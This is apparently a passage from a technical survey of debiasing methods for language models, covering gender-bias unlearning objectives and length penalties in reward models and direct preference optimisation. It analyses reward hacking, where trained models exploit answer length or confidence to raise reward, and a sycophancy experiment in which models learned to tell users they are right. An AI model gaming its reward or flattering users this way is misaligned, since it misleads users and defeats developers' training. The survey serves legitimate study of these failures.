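*GRADIEND* (2025) tests a debiasing method that edits a model's parameters, applying it either before or after fine-tuning on a small pronoun task. GPT-2 kept the benefit only when the edit came last. For most of the other models the order mattered little, since fine-tuning on this task reduced the bias scores by itself. Editing last sometimes lowered accuracy slightly, and engineers have to repeat the edit for every task, which upstream debiasing was attractive for avoiding.

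In *RobustDebias*, Gandhi, Singh and Hegde (2026) build the correction into fine-tuning. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning often amplifies social bias, and replace its average loss with an objective designed to work well across demographic groups. They report much less bias in BERT models with little drop in performance.

People often prompt large generative models without fine-tuning them, so no further training overwrites what the model learned earlier. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) found moderate to strong correlations in this setting between a model's intrinsic bias and its bias on the task.

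## From 2023: gender-bias terms in large generative models

Even when people only prompt a debiased model, the reduction in bias has to extend to prompts and tasks that the debiasing data did not cover. In-context learning means learning from a few worked examples in the prompt.

### Bias in prompted models

Kaneko, Bollegala and Baldwin (2025), in *The Gaps between Fine Tuning and In-context Learning in Bias Evaluation*, tested whether intrinsic scores predict task bias better when the model is not retrained. They scored eight small language models, with 61 to 256 million parameters, for gender bias on three intrinsic tests, including StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. Then they adapted each model to question answering, natural language inference and coreference, and measured its bias again. Pairing each test with each task gives nine correlations for each way of adapting a model.

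| Adaptation | Correlations between intrinsic and task bias |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | −0.02 to 0.25 |
| Training small added layers only | 0.15 to 0.30 |
| Prompting with 16 examples | 0.29 to 0.44 |

Prompting gave the highest correlation in all nine cases, but none of these correlations is strong. With eight models, a correlation must exceed about 0.71 to differ significantly from zero at the 5 per cent level. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar and colleagues found a much stronger correlation of at least 0.94 for gender in coreference resolution. Prompts designed to reduce bias did not consistently remove that correlation.

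Bias may plausibly carry over more directly with prompting because the model uses the same weights for the intrinsic test and the task, so an association that makes "she" likely after "nurse" is available in both. Fine-tuning changes the weights to reflect the task's own data, and Steed and colleagues found that this data alone could produce most of the bias in occupation prediction. Kaneko and colleagues also compared the final internal states of original and debiased models. The average cosine similarity was 0.73 to 0.87 when they debiased through the prompt and 0.51 to 0.70 when they retrained some or all of the weights. Task performance also fell less with prompting at matched levels of debiasing.

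A correlation between two biases does not show that removing one will remove the other. Suppose several models learn a stereotype from their training text to different degrees. In each model, the stereotype affects pronoun probabilities through one set of weights and hiring advice through another. The two biases could correlate perfectly across the models, yet a penalty could equalise the pronoun probabilities without changing the hiring advice. To find out whether it changes both, researchers have to debias a model and then measure its decisions.

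### The KL term

Many recent debiasing objectives come from "unlearning", a family of methods for removing private or harmful content from a trained model. A typical one is

L = λ₁ log p(s) − λ₂ log p(a) + λ_K KL(p‖p₀)

where s is a stereotyped continuation, a is an alternative, p is the model in training and p₀ is a frozen copy of the original. Minimising the first term makes the stereotype less likely, and minimising the second makes the alternative more likely. The third keeps the model near its starting point. It uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two probability distributions over the next word w:

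KL(p‖p₀) = Σ_w p(w) log(p(w)/p₀(w))

The divergence is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise. If the original model gives two words probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and the new one gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1) = 0.51. Swapping the two models gives 0.37, so the order matters. Engineers usually compute this term on text unrelated to the stereotypes, where they want the model to behave as before.

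The first term is risky because log p(s) has no lower limit. The loss can keep falling as the probability of the stereotype approaches zero, so training may turn a preference for one gender into an equally strong preference for the other.

### FACU and the gap between two answers

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this reversal by adding a fourth term, λ_G(p(s) − p(a))², which penalises the gap between the probabilities of the two answers. This term has the same aim as the gender-equalising penalty of 2019. They call the full method fairness-aware concept unlearning (FACU).

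The training data consists of questions about money and work, such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?", with "women" and "men" as the possible answers. The KL term uses general questions from the TruthfulQA dataset. The researchers retrained all the weights of three instruction-tuned models: Llama-3.1 (8 billion parameters), Phi-3 Mini (3.8 billion) and Gemma-2 (2 billion). For the test, they rescaled the probabilities of the two answers to add up to 1 and took the difference, so a gap of zero means the two answers are equally likely. The table shows the gap on held-out questions with different terms in the loss.

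| Terms in the loss | Llama | Gemma | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.560 | 0.614 | 0.418 |
| Lower the stereotype | 0.264 | 0.074 | 0.272 |
| Raise the alternative | 0.236 | 0.074 | 0.122 |
| Gap term | 0.224 | 0.128 | 0.064 |
| KL term | 0.398 | 0.576 | 0.298 |
| All except the gap term | 0.390 | 1.000 | 0.984 |
| All four (FACU) | 0.059 | 0.092 | 0.029 |

FACU cut the gap by 85 to 93 per cent and left perplexity almost unchanged. Without the gap term, Gemma and Phi reversed their bias and chose the anti-stereotypical answer almost every time. Arzaghi and colleagues conclude that all four terms are necessary, but the results clearly support this only for Llama. On Gemma, each of the first two terms worked better alone than all four together.

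Training on the KL term alone should change nothing, because the model and its frozen copy start out identical, so the divergence is already at its minimum and its gradient is zero. Yet in that row, Llama's gap fell from 0.560 to 0.398. Numerical noise or some other feature of the training must have moved the model, and it may have affected the other rows too.

The published gaps also appear to be differences between average probabilities, so a question that leans towards women could cancel one that leans towards men. Phi finished with the smallest gap, but it had the weakest result on a test that counts the questions on which the gap shrank (p = 0.02, compared with less than 10⁻¹¹ for the other two).

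Even with the gap term, balance is not where the loss is lowest. Leave out the KL term and suppose that the two answers share all the probability, with x going to the stereotyped one. The slope of the loss is then

λ₁/x + λ₂/(1 − x) + 4λ_G(2x − 1)

At x = 0.5 the gap term contributes nothing and the slope is 2(λ₁ + λ₂), so training pushes x below 0.5. The slope is positive at every x with the weights the researchers used for Llama (λ₁ = 0.5, λ₂ = 0.25 and λ_G = 1), and also with those they used for Gemma and Phi. In this simplified case the gap term slows the reversal but cannot stop it, so the balanced result probably depends partly on the KL term and on when training stopped. The researchers chose the settings that gave the largest reduction on a separate set of questions, which would favour runs that happened to stop near balance.

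### Other questions about gender

BBQ, the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, contains questions about people from nine kinds of social group. Each question has an ambiguous version and a version with enough added information to answer it. In one ambiguous example, a man and a woman are interviewing an engineering candidate, and the model has to say which of them could not ask technical questions. The right answer is that this can't be determined. A biased model tends to answer the ambiguous version with a stereotype, and may even contradict the added information in the other version.

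Arzaghi and colleagues tested FACU on the gender items in BBQ and CrowS-Pairs without further training. These items include names and pronouns that did not appear in the questions about money.

| Model | BBQ gap, original | BBQ gap, FACU | CrowS-Pairs gap, original | CrowS-Pairs gap, FACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.360 | 0.225 | 0.616 | 0.427 |
| Gemma | 0.621 | 0.328 | 0.654 | 0.488 |
| Phi | 0.519 | 0.469 | 0.631 | 0.600 |

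The gap shrank in every case, but much less than on the original kind of question. For Llama and Gemma, it shrank by between a quarter and a half. Phi, which had the best score on the questions about money, improved by only 10 per cent on BBQ and 5 per cent on CrowS-Pairs. Since the score compares only the stereotyped and anti-stereotyped answers, it does not show whether the models became more likely to answer that the question can't be determined.

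### From questions to decisions

The most important test of FACU used three datasets of real people. The task in ACS Employment, which covers 22,835 residents of Utah, is to predict who has a job. In Adult, which covers 48,842 people, the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and in German Credit, which covers 1,000, it is to predict who is a good credit risk. The researchers turned each person's record into a short text that included their sex.

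They used the language models in two ways. In one, they froze the model and trained a logistic regression on its representations. In the other, they fine-tuned it as a classifier with LoRA, a method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. Two of their fairness measures are

demographic parity gap = |P(ŷ = 1 | man) − P(ŷ = 1 | woman)|

equalised odds gap = Σ_y |P(ŷ = 1 | y, man) − P(ŷ = 1 | y, woman)|

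where ŷ is the prediction and y is the true outcome. The first compares how often men and women receive a positive prediction. The second makes the comparison separately for people whose true outcome was positive and people whose true outcome was negative, then adds the differences. Lower is better on both. The table gives the results for the fine-tuned classifiers, averaged over three divisions of the data into training and test sets.

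| Dataset | Model | Demographic parity gap, original | With FACU | Equalised odds gap, original | With FACU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employment | Llama | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.275 | 0.265 |
| | Gemma | 0.047 | 0.039 | 0.258 | 0.244 |
| | Phi | 0.075 | 0.073 | 0.318 | 0.288 |
| Income | Llama | 0.308 | 0.303 | 0.300 | 0.280 |
| | Gemma | 0.313 | 0.303 | 0.315 | 0.280 |
| | Phi | 0.342 | 0.331 | 0.399 | 0.362 |
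| Credit | Llama | 0.050 | 0.118 | 0.130 | 0.240 |
| | Gemma | 0.107 | 0.078 | 0.221 | 0.167 |
| | Phi | 0.138 | 0.070 | 0.214 | 0.109 |

Decisions usually became fairer, but only slightly. On the two larger datasets, the demographic parity gap fell by 4 per cent on average and the equalised odds gap by 8 per cent, after the intrinsic score had fallen by at least 85 per cent. With Llama, for example, the gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have a high income fell from 30.8 to 30.3 percentage points. Accuracy on these two datasets hardly changed.

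The changes on German Credit are larger and vary in direction. They are also the least reliable, because the dataset covers so few people. The fine-tuned models were 64 to 68 per cent accurate on this dataset, worse than a logistic regression that used no language model (74 per cent).

Both measures in the table improved in eight of nine cases, and the paper gives a p-value of 0.019 for each, which matches the result of a one-sided sign test with eight successes out of nine. This test ignores the size of the changes and treats the nine results as independent, although three models share each dataset. A third measure, the difference in accuracy between men and women, improved in seven cases (p = 0.089). The paper says in one place that all the fairness measures improved significantly, but the improvement in this third measure was not significant.

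A lower demographic parity gap is also not always an improvement. In the employment data, 51 per cent of men and 41 per cent of women had jobs, so a perfect classifier would have a gap of 0.10. Every language model in the table had a smaller gap than that before FACU. Equalised odds is the better measure here, because a perfect classifier would have an equalised odds gap of zero.

On the two larger datasets, the frozen models kept no more of FACU's effect than the fine-tuned models did, which is evidence against fine-tuning overwriting that effect. FACU reduced the frozen models' demographic parity gap by 4 per cent and their equalised odds gap by 5 per cent. Freezing did help when the researchers combined FACU with counterfactual data augmentation of the task data. On employment, the three frozen models had demographic parity gaps of 0.071 to 0.084 originally, 0.054 to 0.071 with FACU alone,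 0.061 to 0.080 with augmentation alone, and 0.014 to 0.016 with both. After fine-tuning, the combination was no better than FACU alone on this measure.

All of these decisions came from classifiers trained on the outcomes in each dataset, including any bias in them. The study did not test FACU on decisions made from a prompt alone. In a separate experiment without task training, the original models' accuracy was too low or unstable for their fairness scores to mean much.

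### BiasUnlearn

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning*, also combine forgetting, an alternative and a KL term, but they deal with reversal differently. Their method, BiasUnlearn, replaces log p(s) with

(2/β) log(1 + r^β), where r = p(s)/p₀(s)

The gradient of this term with respect to log p(s) is 2r^β/(1 + r^β), which equals 1 at the start, when r = 1. With β = 1, it falls to 0.18 once the stereotype is a tenth as likely, so the pressure fades. The method also puts some anti-stereotypical text among the examples to forget. If the stereotype score for one kind of bias drops below 50 on a small development set, training swaps the two sets of examples and pushes the other way.

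They trained on one part of StereoSet and tested on another, so the first two columns below show results on new examples from the same source. The scores are for gender, and 50 is ideal.

| Model | StereoSet, original | BiasUnlearn | CrowS-Pairs, original | BiasUnlearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 65.58 | 52.44 | 59.16 | 52.31 |
| GPT-2 large | 65.29 | 53.90 | 59.16 | 52.96 |
| Mistral-7B | 69.83 | 51.40 | 62.98 | 51.15 |
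| Llama-3-8B | 75.29 | 54.69 | 60.31 | 49.62 |

The language modelling score fell by at most 1.4 points. But for each model, the researchers used one checkpoint (a version saved during training) for CrowS-Pairs and a different one for the other test, so the table does not show that any single checkpoint does well on both.

For the remaining tests, they kept the StereoSet checkpoint and prompted instruction-tuned models without training them further. Of all the tests in these studies, these come closest to how people use such models. Bias on BBQ fell. GPT-4 judged 25 per cent of Llama-3-8B's text continuations biased on gender, down from 50 per cent. In a multi-turn conversation test, the share of biased responses, not counting refusals, fell from 68 to 45 per cent, but in another conversation test it fell only from 22 to 21 per cent.

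Liu and colleagues also trained the debiasing weights on base models and then added them to the instruction-tuned versions. Llama's gender score on StereoSet fell from 68.15 to 51.64, and Mistral's from 72.16 to 57.27. They infer that fine-tuned versions of an unbiased base model will also be essentially unbiased. The experiment does not test this, because they added the weights after the instruction tuning, which therefore could not overwrite them. The results do suggest that a developer could compute the correction once and reuse it on related models.

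### A KL term can protect the bias

A KL term penalises any change in the model's predictions, including the change debiasing is meant to produce. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing the Performance Trade-off in Moral Alignment*, fine-tuned BERT and Llama-3.2-1B on 10,000 news texts with swapped gender words, with and without a KL term. BERT reached a satisfactory StereoSet score at all three penalty weights they tried, from 0.001 to 0.1, but the KL term did little to protect its language modelling. With Llama, the term kept the model from learning the fairness objective and did not preserve the original model's behaviour, as perplexity rose from 19 to 40.

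In the same study, forgetting by itself made BERT look fair, which is another reason not to rely on StereoSet alone. BERT also reached a score of 50 after training on news without any gendered words, and then tended to move past 50 towards the opposite stereotype. Its perplexity rose much more than it did with the swapped text.

Arzaghi and colleagues likewise report that a strong KL term can keep a model close to its original biased predictions, and they suggest that this limited the gains in their fine-tuned classifiers. But when they tried weights from 0.05 to 1, aiming for the greatest reduction in bias, they selected 1 for the KL term in all three models, which complicates this explanation.

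The effect of the KL term may depend on which text it covers. Suppose it covers the same question as the gap term, and the original model gives the stereotyped answer a probability of 0.8. Minimising (2x − 1)² + λ_K KL(p‖p₀) lowers that probability to 0.61 at λ_K = 1, but only to 0.76 at λ_K = 10. If the KL term covers unrelated questions instead, a model could in principle reduce both terms to zero, though this is difficult in practice because changing shared weights for one question can affect answers to others.

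The term can also help when the other terms overcorrect for bias. In an ablation of BiasUnlearn on GPT-2 large, removing it moved the overall stereotype score from 53.73 to 43.14, past the ideal of 50, and lowered the language modelling score from 92.95 to 88.22. A suitable λ_K therefore depends on how strongly the rest of the loss counteracts bias, and a value that works for one model may prevent debiasing in another.

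### Kinds of bias outside the training data

HEIMAT, the method in *A Heuristic Perspective on Debiasing Language Models* (August 2026), uses the KL divergence to penalise differences between predictions when only the demographic word in the prompt changes:

L = (1/n) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ‖p̄)

Here pᵢ is the prediction with the i-th demographic word, and p̄ is the average prediction over all n words. This quantity is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the demographic word does not change the prediction.

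The researchers debiased models for gender and race only, then scored them on the seven other categories in CrowS-Pairs, where the ideal score is 50. BERT improved on five, including religion (71.39 to 43.81) and sexual orientation (67.92 to 45.24), but got worse on age (55.23 to 63.22) and nationality (62.94 to 64.15). Across three English and two French models, 26 of the 35 scores moved closer to 50.

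That is encouraging, but some of the categories are very small. Disability has 60 sentence pairs, so one pair changes the score by 1.7 points. Scores that start far from 50 also have more room to move towards it by chance. BERT's average score on a set of language-understanding tasks stayed at about 79, so serious damage to the model is an unlikely explanation. All five were BERT-type models. The paper also debiased GPT-2 and Llama-2 but scored them only on gender and race, so it does not show whether the benefit spreads to other categories in generative models.

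### One method, several datasets

RobustDebias, the method of Gandhi and colleagues, changes the loss without adding a penalty term. It adapts a general approach that minimises the loss of the worst-off group:

min over θ, max over g, of E_g[loss]

where θ stands for the model's weights and g for a group of training sentences. RobustDebias forms the groups automatically, with some information about the kind of bias in each sentence, and concentrates on the largest losses within them. The researchers trained BERT-type models to fill in hidden words in HolisticBias, a collection of template sentences about demographic groups, and tested them on three other datasets. The table shows BERT after training on two versions of HolisticBias. The first covers gender, race and religion, and the second adds more numerous sentences about body type, age and ability.

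| Test | Three kinds of bias, ordinary loss | RobustDebias | Six kinds, ordinary loss | RobustDebias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StereoSet, overall (ideal 50) | 59.15 | 52.25 | 63.93 | 56.46 |
| CrowS-Pairs, gender (ideal 50) | 57.65 | 52.25 | 62.56 | 55.56 |
| SEAT, gender (ideal 0) | 0.62 | 0.25 | 0.84 | 0.58 |

The advantage over ordinary training holds on all three tests, but the scores are clearly worse when a smaller share of the training data is about gender, race and religion. All three tests are intrinsic, so they don't measure decisions on a task.

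Parihar, Parde and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models*, keep the ordinary loss and change the training data. They swap the gendered words in news commentary, then use Llama-3-8B to rewrite each sentence with more context. They discard the 30 per cent of rewrites with the highest semantic uncertainty under the model they want to debias, and train that model on the rest.

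The main gain over plain augmentation was in language modelling. BERT's StereoSet language-modelling score was 79.87 originally, 68.41 after plain augmentation and 78.67 with the new method. Its stereotype score improved only from 59.95 to 57.75 with the new method (58.55 with plain augmentation), and its CrowS-Pairs score fell from 58.01 to 53.43 (54.96 with plain augmentation). The researchers then fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2 on BiasBios, sentence similarity and natural language inference. The new method did about as well on bias as plain augmentation, except on sentence similarity, where it did better for BERT. Matching plain augmentation on BiasBios means little, since Webster and colleagues had already found that augmentation before fine-tuning did not help there.

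## From 2023: penalties on length and style in preference training

Developers usually train chat models further on judgements about which of two answers is better. The longer answer wins more than half of these comparisons in many datasets, so length can become a shortcut to a high score.

### Reward models and direct preference optimisation

Each comparison consists of a prompt x, a chosen answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers first train a reward model, which gives every answer a score r(x, y). Its loss is

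L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns a difference in scores into the probability that a person would choose the first answer. A difference of 2, for example, means 88 per cent. The engineers then train the language model to write answers with high rewards, minus β times a KL term that keeps it close to its starting point. The best model for this objective has probabilities proportional to

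π₀(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β)

where π₀ is the starting model.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model. Solving the last formula for r gives β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)), plus a constant that cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. DPO uses this "implicit reward" in its loss.

### How length becomes a shortcut

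Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, applied RLHF to 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human ratings of answers to general questions, Stack uses votes from technical forums, and RLCD consists of dialogues with machine-generated preferences. Lengths are in tokens (words or parts of words).

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
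| Correlation of reward with length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length before reinforcement learning | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after it | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate against the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate, reward for length only | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The raters only mildly preferred longer answers, but the reward models amplified this preference. Their most confident predictions, right or wrong, mostly favored the longer answer. To separate length from other improvements, the researchers grouped answers into 20-token length bands and compared rewards within each band. On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from answers moving into longer bands.

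The last row comes from replacing the reward model with a formula that only measures how close an answer is to a target length. It did about as well as the learned reward. The judges' possible preference for length can't fully explain this result, though they were language models and may have one. Training for length evidently changed the answers in other ways too. On WebGPT, the model trained for length won 56 per cent of the time with answers averaging 118 tokens, while picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won 48 per cent of the time with an average of 141 tokens.

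Simple remedies gave inconsistent results. A length penalty during reinforcement learning made training fail on two datasets. On RLCD it shortened answers from 94 to 72 tokens, but the penalised model won only 44 per cent of comparisons with the unpenalised one. Balancing the data, so that longer answers won no more often than shorter ones, removed most of the correlation with length on WebGPT, but it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, barely better than guessing. On Stack, balancing produced much shorter answers that won 57 per cent of comparisons with the ordinary RLHF model.

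### A length term in direct preference optimisation

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, subtract α|y| from the reward, where |y| is the number of tokens and α is the penalty weight. The best model's probabilities are then proportional to

π₀(y|x) exp((r(x, y) − α|y|)/β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a 300-token answer with a reward of 2.0 and a 200-token answer with a reward of 1.6. With β = 0.5 and no penalty, training makes the longer answer e^0.8 ≈ 2.2 times as likely as the shorter one. With a penalty of α = 0.01 per token, the rewards become −1.0 and −0.4, and the shorter answer is e^1.2 ≈ 3.3 times as likely. At α = 0.004, the penalty on the longer answer's extra 100 tokens cancels its 0.4 advantage in reward, so the two answers are equally likely. The penalty applies equally to padding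 and useful detail.

Writing this penalty into DPO gives

L = −log σ(d + α(|y_w| − |y_l|))

where d is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. The plus sign may look like a mistake, but it gives length credit for the choices that length can explain, so the model has less to learn from them. At the start of training d is zero, and under ordinary DPO every pair produces a training signal of 0.5. With α = 0.01, the signal is 0.27 if the chosen answer is 100 tokens longer and 0.73 if it is 100 tokens shorter. This is product of experts again, with a bias-only model that sees only the two lengths and gives the chosen answer a probability of σ(α(|y_w| − |y_l|)).

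Park and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on dialogues and on summaries of Reddit posts. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 in the dialogues), yet ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long. The length term kept answers much closer to their original length without significantly changing the win rate, as judged by GPT-4.

At matched length, the penalised models' win rates were close to 20 per cent better on dialogues and 15 per cent better on summaries. A larger β held the unpenalised models in this comparison near the starting model, which kept their answers short but also limited what they could learn. The gain therefore shows that a length term is a better way to control length than a large β, but it does not show that the term improves answers in general.

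The test prompts came from the same two datasets as the training data. On answers from those datasets, the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length, but on the trained models' own answers, length explained 30 to 46 per cent of the reward's variance, even with the penalty. This is partly because the implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and each token of a model's own text adds a positive amount on average, so longer answers tend to score higher.

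*Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) changed DPO in a different way, which shortened answers by 10 to 40 per cent and reportedly improved performance.

### Separate heads for length and quality

In *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), the reward model has two output heads, r_Q for quality and r_L for length. The loss is

L = −log σ(Δr_Q + Δr_L) + λ_L(|ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length)) + λ_O|w_Q · w_L|

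where Δ means the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's, ρ is the correlation within a training batch, and w_Q and w_L are the weights of the two heads. The two heads together have to explain the human choices. The second term pushes the quality head towards zero correlation with length and the length head towards perfect correlation, and the third keeps their weights at right angles. After training, engineers discard the length head and use r_Q alone as the reward.

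Chen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on about 22,000 comparisons from the OpenAssistant dataset and tested it on held-out comparisons from the same source.

| | Ordinary reward model | Quality head |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation of reward with length | 0.422 | 0.008 |
| Accuracy, all pairs | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Accuracy when people chose the longer answer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
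| Accuracy when people chose the shorter answer | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The last row shows that the separation was incomplete, although the first row suggests otherwise. When people chose the shorter answer, the quality head still scored the longer one higher more than half the time. People chose the longer answer in 66 per cent of the test pairs. The accuracies imply that the ordinary model favoured it in about 78 per cent and the quality head in about 73 per cent, so even the corrected model overvalued length. The two rows probably differ because the correlation pools answers to many prompts, while each comparison is between answers to the same prompt.

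Language models trained with this reward did well on new prompts. On 300 open-ended prompts from another dataset, LIMA, GPT-4 rated their answers above those of ordinary RLHF models, including ones trained with a length penalty, at almost every length. Eight students who compared answers of similar average length also preferred the ODIN models, though their instructions listed brevity as a criterion. On four benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning, the ODIN models scored within about one point of ordinary RLHF models.

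### Equal rewards across length groups

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, sort answers into groups by length and penalise differences between the groups' rewards:

L = −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)) + λ Σ MMD(P_m, P_n)

Here P_m is the distribution of rewards in group m, the sum runs over pairs of groups, and MMD is the measure of distance between distributions that Veitch and colleagues used in their invariance penalty. The same formula works for other features, such as a flattering phrase or a demographic group. An "unconditional" version compares all answers, while a "conditional" version compares chosen answers only with chosen ones and rejected answers only with rejected ones.

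At a given answer length, the penalised models had higher win rates than a standard reward model with a length penalty. As λ increased, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. The paper shows these results only in graphs.

One experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. The researchers added "Yes, you are right." to the chosen answer in 80 per cent of training pairs and to the rejected answer in the rest. They then sampled 50 answers to each test prompt and measured the share of prompts for which all 50 contained the phrase. This share was 92.7 per cent with an ordinary reward model, 62.6 per cent with the unconditional penalty and 19.8 per cent with the conditional one. The measure exaggerates the improvement, because a single answer without the phrase excludes a prompt from the count. If every answer had the same chance of containing the phrase, 19.8 per cent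 would mean that the model still used it in 97 per cent of its answers.

Wang and colleagues also tested for discrimination on new data. They trained on dialogues that mention demographic groups and tested on Discrim-eval, a separate set of questions about decisions such as who should get a kidney transplant. Lower scores mean a person's demographics affect the decision less. When the question stated the person's gender, the score fell from 0.032 without a penalty to about 0.009 with either penalty, still above the 0.003 measured before preference training. When the question only implied gender, the score fell from 0.181 to 0.070 with the unconditional penalty but rose to 0.264 with the conditional one, which had done best on sycophancy.

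Reducing bias can also lower accuracy on the task. On film reviews that mentioned a suspect topic, such as music, the conditional penalty reduced the topic's influence on sentiment predictions but lowered average accuracy from 74 to 58 per cent. The unconditional penalty reduced the influence less and raised accuracy to 88 per cent.

### Whether another cue takes over

Length is only one of the surface patterns a reward model can learn. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also covers paragraphs, exclamation marks, bold type and words repeated from the prompt. A language model penalized for length could exploit one of these instead.

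Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with the reward r − λn/100, where r is the reward before the penalty, λ is the penalty weight and n is the number of tokens. They trained four models at each weight and tested them on questions from other datasets, including MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and TriviaQA, which requires answers in the model's own words.

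| | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence on TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Correct answers abandoned when the user objected | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

The penalty shortened answers, but at λ = 8 the model got many more TriviaQA questions wrong while stating slightly higher confidence. Lamparth and colleagues conclude that training for reward then favored confidence instead of length. They suggest that a length penalty discourages hedging, which reward models already tend to give lower scores.

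The loss of accuracy is good evidence of a harmful side effect, and a multiple-choice test alone would not have detected it. The evidence for a new shortcut is weaker. Confidence rose by only four points, and the researchers did not check whether the reward now depended more on confidence. Agreement with the user did not change significantly, and the researchers did not measure formatting.

Their theory explains when such a shift should happen. Suppose that the reward is a weighted sum of several features, that these features follow a normal distribution in the starting model's answers, and that length has weight a. Removing the length term changes the average of any other feature by

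−(a/β) × Cov(length, feature)

where Cov is the covariance in the starting model's answers. If confident answers tend to be short, the covariance is negative and confidence rises. If good answers tend to be long, quality falls. Agreement with the user could rise in the same way. In 14,375 responses by eight language models to Reddit users whom other users had judged to be in the wrong, the responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter.

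Because the covariance depends on the language model, the same corrected reward model can help one language model and harm another. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish these cases. The remedy is to train the language model with the corrected reward, or use that reward to select answers, and then measure the quality and several other features of the resulting answers. Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published methods and found none with enough reported results to rule out a shift to another cue.

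They also tested two existing corrections that engineers apply after training a reward model. Each of five reward models picked the best of 64 answers to every prompt. One correction fits a curve that predicts reward from length and subtracts the prediction. On general instructions, it cut the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04 across all prompts, but among answers to the same prompt the correlation grew from 0.10 to 0.12. On maths problems, the share of one reward model's picks that were correct fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent. ODIN's accuracy figures suggest the same weakness.

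The other correction, from *One Bias After Another* (Fein and colleagues, 2026), removes a length direction from the reward model's representation, much as the 2016 hard method removed a gender direction from embeddings. It reduced the correlation within prompts to about 0.04 on general instructions and 0.01 on maths, and improved the picks on general instructions for four of the five reward models. Fein worked on both studies, so an independent comparison would be useful.

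### When longer answers are better

A longer answer may contain an explanation or caveat that a shorter one leaves out, so penalizing length can remove a legitimate signal. Singhal and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. ODIN's accuracy fell by 4.4 points on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer. In five of the 30 published works that Lamparth and colleagues surveyed, the correction made answers worse in at least one setting.

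Fein and colleagues answer that the aim should be a reward that length does not affect when correctness is held fixed, not one unrelated to length overall. They test this with maths problems, where an answer can become much longer and remain correct. An older reward model gave wordy answers higher scores, but some of the newest ones overcorrected and gave them lower scores. Such a model may score a short wrong answer above a long right one, and a further length penalty would make this bias worse.

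The conditional penalty of Wang and colleagues partly addresses the same objection. As in the earlier example of reviews from two websites, comparing only examples with the same label largely keeps the penalty from treating a real difference in quality as bias. The penalty still assumes that chosen answers of different lengths are equally good, which may be false if people accept a long answer only when it is excellent.

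Other methods do not penalise length explicitly. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to list what makes an answer good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then trains the reward model on pairs that differ in one of these qualities, and on pairs labelled as ties that differ mainly in other respects. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) adds a term to the loss that scores how well an answer fits its prompt. This raised a 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 3.6 per cent on RewardBench, a separate collection of comparisons, but an overall gain does not show how much the model still relies on length.

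Newer tests target style directly, but a reward model that overcorrects can still score well on them. *BiasReducer* (2026) introduces a set of human comparisons in which people preferred the shorter answer, and the longer answer is at least 1.3 times as long and has at least as much formatting. A reward model that always chose the shorter answer would get a perfect score. A matching set in which people preferred the longer answer would expose that mistake.
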